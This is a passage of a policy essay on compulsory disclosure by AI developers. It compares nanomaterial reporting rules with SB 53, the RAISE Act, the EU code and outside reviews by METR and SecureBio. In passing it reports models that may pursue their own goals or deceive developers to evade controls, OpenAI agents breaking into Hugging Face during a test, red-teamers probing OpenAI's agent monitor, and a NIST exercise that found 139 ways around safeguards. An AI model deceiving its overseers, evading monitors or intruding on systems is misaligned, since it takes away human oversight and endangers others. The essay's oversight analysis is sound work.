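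Outside reviewers could help. The 21 cryptographers who assessed the lattice papers had no stake in Anthropic's reputation, and their assessment calmed people when the company's own might not have. Eurasia Review proposes that such groups publish short, dated updates separating what they know, what must stay confidential and what people should do. It compares this with how astronomers handled an asteroid in 2025, when they announced a 2.8% chance of a collision with Earth and lowered the estimate to almost nothing a week later. Cryptographers could not show their data as the astronomers did, but they could at least say whether they had seen the evidence and agreed with the official advice.

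They could also ask when the secrecy will end. A patent secrecy order lapses after a year unless an agency renews it, and someone who reports a software flaw usually sets a deadline for disclosure at the time of the report. OpenAI and Anthropic have not said when they will publish their methods, or who will decide.

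## Laws and outside checks that make developers disclose

No outsider can make OpenAI or Anthropic say when they will publish their codebreaking methods. On some other subjects, the law requires people who hold information to report it to an overseer. Canadian laboratories have to report infections, and American biologists with federal grants have to report dangerous results within a day. Makers of nanomaterials came under such laws well before AI developers did, with rather disappointing results.

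A reporting law has to specify who must report, what triggers a report, who reads it, what a company may keep confidential and what happens if the company fails to report. A mistake in one of these can make the others ineffective. Heavy fines, for example, achieve little if the reports contain nothing a health agency can use.

### Nanomaterials, from asking to ordering

Governments first asked nanomaterial firms to disclose information voluntarily. Britain opened a scheme in 2006 and received nine submissions in the first 16 months. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started its own in January 2008. According to WilmerHale's *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008), the agency thought that about 600 firms made or used these materials and expected between a quarter and a half of them (150 to 300) to take part.

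Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Publishes NMSP Interim Report* reports that by December 2008, 29 companies or associations had sent the EPA information on 123 nanomaterials, and seven more companies had promised to. That is about 5% of the firms. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, complained in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* that the submissions covered less than a tenth of the 1,000 or more nanomaterials probably on the market. The EPA cautioned that companies had not necessarily confirmed its comparisons, so this share is approximate. The submissions contained little health or environmental data, and companies kept much of the rest from the public by marking it as confidential business information.

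The poor turnout is easy to understand, because a company that volunteers a worrying test result may give the regulator a reason to act, while a competitor that says nothing carries on as before. The firms that volunteer are therefore likely to be the ones with reassuring results. But many of the others had probably never tested their materials and had no results to disclose, so low turnout doesn't prove that they were hiding hazards.

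EPA published the compulsory American rule, *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017), on 12 January 2017, eight days before a new president took office. It took effect that August, three months later than planned. *EPA Issues Final Guidance on Nanotechnology Reporting Rule* (2018) explains that it applies to solid nanomaterials that are already on the national inventory of chemicals and meet certain other criteria. Companies that make, import or process them had a year to report. They must report what the material is, how much of it they handle, how they make and use it, how people might be exposed and what they already know about its effects on health. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) put the maximum penalty at $37,500 a day for each violation, or nearly $14 million for a year of not reporting.

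The rule removed the incentive to keep quiet but did not address the lack of testing, because a company has to report only what it knows or could reasonably find out. A company also reports each material once instead of every year, so the EPA may not learn that production has since grown tenfold.

Companies may still claim confidentiality, but they have to justify the claim, and the EPA sees the information either way. Under amendments that Congress passed in 2016, most such claims lapse after ten years unless the company renews them, and health and safety studies generally do not qualify. This arrangement is sensible, because a rival might profit from knowing how a firm coats its particles, but a regulator needs that information to judge them. The public benefits less, because the rule created no register where workers could look up the powders they handle.

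The rule is still in effect. In 2024 the EPA asked to keep collecting the reports, and its request, *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, lists justifying secrecy claims among the costs to companies. Small firms are exempt, and the EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* states that the agency needs to change the size limits that define them.

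France went further in 2013 with a compulsory register called R-Nano. Anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticulate form has to declare it by 1 May, according to Service Public's *On-line reporting of substances in the nanoparticulate state (R-Nano)*. Because distributors report too, officials should be able to follow a material from the factory towards the shop. The government publishes the substances and their general uses.

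In practice, officials often cannot use the register to trace materials. After eight years, ANSES, the French health and safety agency that runs it, found that companies had supplied too little data, or data too poor, for tracing materials or for health agencies to use. The fine for not declaring is only about €3,000, plus €300 for each further day, but raising it would do little to improve the data because it would mostly punish firms that file nothing. To get usable data, an agency has to check the forms and send the bad ones back, which costs money every year.

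France may also change what counts as a nanomaterial. In July 2025 officials asked how adopting a definition recommended by the European Union would affect the register, and ANSES replied in its *Note d'appui scientifique et technique* (2026). A new definition changes who has to report and makes it hard to compare one year's figures with the next.

### AI that never leaves the company

Unlike nanomaterials, which mostly reach people through factories and products, an AI model can do harm before it has any customers. Yet most safety testing takes place shortly before release. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because the main danger is to the buyer. METR, the non-profit in Berkeley, California, that published the paper and evaluates AI models, worries that before this testing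 takes place, thieves may steal a model, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue some goal of its own while it helps with research.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is based on the expectation that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can use them. If those systems take over much of the research, a company might lose control of them without outsiders noticing, or it might keep control and quietly gain far more power than its rivals or the government.

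A company can now use a model for research without ever selling it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Two more followed by October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A law that requires a safety report when a company releases a model would not cover Model 2.

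These hidden models also affect what outsiders can work out for themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had continued at about its usual rate, apart from one jump, but the argument fails once unreleased models are included.

The same August report disclosed a lapse that no customer could have found. Anthropic has filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 until April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Vendors had vetted these people, and access is not evidence of misuse. An outside expert who tested the public version during those eleven months would have found the filters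 working and might have reported no problem.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the first author of *AI 2027*, makes the broader argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025). He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task. If a company trains one in secret, only a few people can check whether it is safe, and the same few decide what to do with it. The first objection applies Kantrowitz's point about errors to AI. The second would hold even if the people in charge made no errors, because they would still have no right to so much power.

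OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever was already arguing for secrecy in a 2016 email, reproduced by Willison (2024). He reasoned that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He thought it would be right to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of technology races gives this view some support, because in the model public knowledge of rivals' strength is most dangerous near the end of the race.

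Sutskever and Kokotajlo are mostly talking about different information. Sutskever wanted to withhold the science of how to build the system. In 2024 Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball asked companies to disclose what their unreleased models could do, what goals they were training them to follow and why they considered them safe. A company can reveal most of that without explaining its methods. Some of it would still help a rival judge how hard it had to compete, and a government that learned its enemy had an AI that was superhuman at hacking might do something rash. But secrecy has often hidden a project from the wrong people. Most of Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project while Soviet spies were reporting on it.

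### What the AI laws require

The table compares two American state laws with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding, and a company that does not sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Signing from August 2025, fines under the AI Act from August 2026 |
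| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Register with the state and publish a safety framework | Give regulators a safety framework and a risk report on each model |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What public versions may omit | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security or the public | Much the same | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive business information |
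| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle the gravest risks, and an anonymous channel | Nothing of its own, though general state labour law applies | A promise not to retaliate, backed by EU whistleblower law |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two state laws and takes effect on the same day as New York's. Unlike those laws, it requires an independent audit of every large developer each year from 2028.

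The full duties in California and New York fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This threshold spares start-ups and universities, which seldom have the computing power to train such models anyway. For a company just above it, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the publicity would probably hurt more. The maximum European fine is at least fifteen times as large.

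California requires developers to report only four kinds of "critical safety incident", most of which count only if someone has already been hurt. Anthropic has proposed a similar list for other legislation. If a foreign government copied a company's model weights, as China does in *AI 2027*, the company would not have to tell California unless death or injury followed. Under the European code, the company should report such a theft within five days.

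The fourth kind of incident, which doesn't require anyone to be harmed, is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Nobody was injured, so whether California's law required a report would depend on how one reads that definition, and lawyers could easily still be arguing about it after the 15-day reporting deadline. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because near misses are much more common than crashes. If an AI law requires reports only after injuries, regulators will have few to learn from.

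The European duties apply mainly to models that reach the market, so a model that stays inside the company may escape them. California's law covers internal use better. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use themselves, normally every three months. This requirement would cover Model 2. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027 the office must also publish a yearly report on incidents, without naming the companies.

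California and Europe differ in who sees the unredacted framework. A company in California may cut trade secrets from the version it publishes if it describes the kind of material it removed and explains why, and it must keep the full text for five years. No state official routinely reads that text, so the company is usually the only judge of its own redactions and is tempted to cut material that is merely embarrassing. In Europe, the regulator, the AI Office, receives the full framework and only the public gets the shorter one, much as the EPA receives all the information about a nanomaterial.

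### Employees who speak up

California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except in good faith. Only someone who has seen a developer's private evidence can notice such a statement, and employees see most of that evidence.

For a time, OpenAI required departing employees to promise not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused to sign such an agreement when he resigned in 2024, believing that he would lose his shares in the company, which made up most of his family's wealth. Few people would take that risk, so the company might have kept many warnings quiet without threatening anyone. After the terms became public that May, OpenAI said it would not take away anyone's shares and released former employees from the agreements.

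California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. The protection covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious risks. An engineer who notices a problem in someone else's project has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, though much of what could go wrong with AI is legal.

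The law does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. That seems right when the employee would be disclosing a method that could help an attacker, since the attorney general can act on the information without publishing it. It is less satisfactory when officials already know and have done nothing, as in *AI 2027*.

### Reviewers who see what the public cannot

An outside reviewer has more freedom than an employee to publish criticism, if the company gives them access. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it said the public version of a risk report would omit text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, as well as commercially sensitive text whose release would benefit the public too little to justify the loss. It said some external reviewers would see the full report.

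SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, read the unredacted chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February report. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* lists the resulting review, by Andrew Liu, which SecureBio described as the first of its kind. There is a very good reason for redaction here, since a full account of how a model might help somebody make a weapon could also help somebody make one. A specialist bound to secrecy can check the reasoning without spreading it.

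*Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of the later model Claude Mythos 5.1, shows how far outsiders get without such access. Using only public evidence, it agrees with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare experts needed to create a new chemical or biological weapon. But it points out that only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons, and it raises the suspicion that one automated test had given the model too few resources to do its best. Public evidence could not settle either doubt. The review recommends SecureBio's approach, in which a reviewer gets all the private data behind the judgement and answers to follow-up questions, as the minimum for every major model. It also expresses concern that Anthropic had published no outside assessment of these risks for Mythos 5.1.

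The terms of access affect how informative such a review is. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic was setting up in October 2026. Reviewers in the first tier, which includes SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact details. The third adds access close to an employee's. A reader who sees a favourable review from the first tier cannot tell whether an unfavourable one would have been published. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after SecureBio finishes its current work on the August report.

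METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have company computers and desks. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions. METR can object publicly to a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

METR is free to disagree with Anthropic and has done so. In February, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. After reading non-public material, METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), from two months earlier, was more favorable. METR read the unredacted text for that review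 and found the evidence generally clear.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

METR's most important review ran from 12 August to 29 October and covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It began before the tiers existed. METR interviewed Anthropic staff and saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and the company's internal forecasts.

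METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the estimate's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and individual productivity gains don't necessarily speed up the whole company by the same amount.

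METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Only someone who had seen both versions could have made that comparison, which is the best argument for giving outside reviewers access to private reports.

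METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and used that right heavily. METR could freely state its conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. But it acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the data, so the public has to rely on one interpretation of evidence that other experts might interpret differently.

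The redactions matter most for the forecast. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles. Outsiders therefore see hardly any of the reasoning behind METR's least certain finding, which is also the one governments most need.

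Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was warning about. The second reason is a good one, but it protects the same information as the first, so outsiders cannot tell how much Anthropic would have cut if it had no competitors.

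If a second reviewer with different habits and funders read the same unredacted evidence and reached the same conclusion, the public would depend less on METR without learning any more of Anthropic's methods. A government agency could also read the evidence, as the EPA reads confidential reports on nanomaterials.

Publishing only the conclusion still had an effect. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. Five days after the report, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Securities law requires companies to warn investors about serious risks, so it may have done as much to bring about this disclosure as any AI law.

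Companies choose their own reviewers, and Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models and depends on them for access, so it has some reason to stay on good terms. Each additional reviewer is also another place from which secrets can leak. METR now holds secrets that somebody may want to steal, and its *Updates* record that attackers took one of its access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

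The same list shows what companies can gain. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published the results of three weeks of attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several weaknesses that OpenAI had missed. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

### When the government keeps the secret

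Compulsory disclosure depends on the overseer using what it learns. In October 2024, NIST and a company called Humane Intelligence ran a two-day exercise at a conference in Arlington, Virginia, where about 40 researchers tried to defeat the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that the participants found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards, and that parts of NIST's own guide to AI risks were too vague to use.

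NIST never published the report. A participant confirms this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and invites readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025. People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that such studies were also very hard to release under President Biden. NIST and its parent department declined to comment, so the explanation of the motive comes from anonymous sources.

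Withholding part of the report could have been justified, because the 139 working methods were an information hazard until the companies had fixed the weaknesses involved. Company representatives attended the exercise and could start fixing their own systems, but other developers with the same weaknesses learned nothing. The faults in NIST's guide were no use to an attacker, so NIST could have published those at once and the methods some months later, as people who report software flaws do. In July 2025 the new administration's AI plan called for more testing of this kind.

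The federal government has since learned much more about unreleased models but has told the public little about how it judges them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which companies give officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If officials have already rejected or withdrawn several models, as VandeHei reported, the companies need to know what standard they failed to meet, and the public needs a way to tell whether the decisions were about safety, politics or a competitor's complaint.

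Officials have good reason to keep some of this secret, because a list of what the tests look for would help a developer train a model to pass them, and details of a failure might help an attacker. They could still publish which models they tested, who tested them, how many they rejected and the general reasons. A yearly public report like the one the biology policy requires would give Congress a basis for questions.
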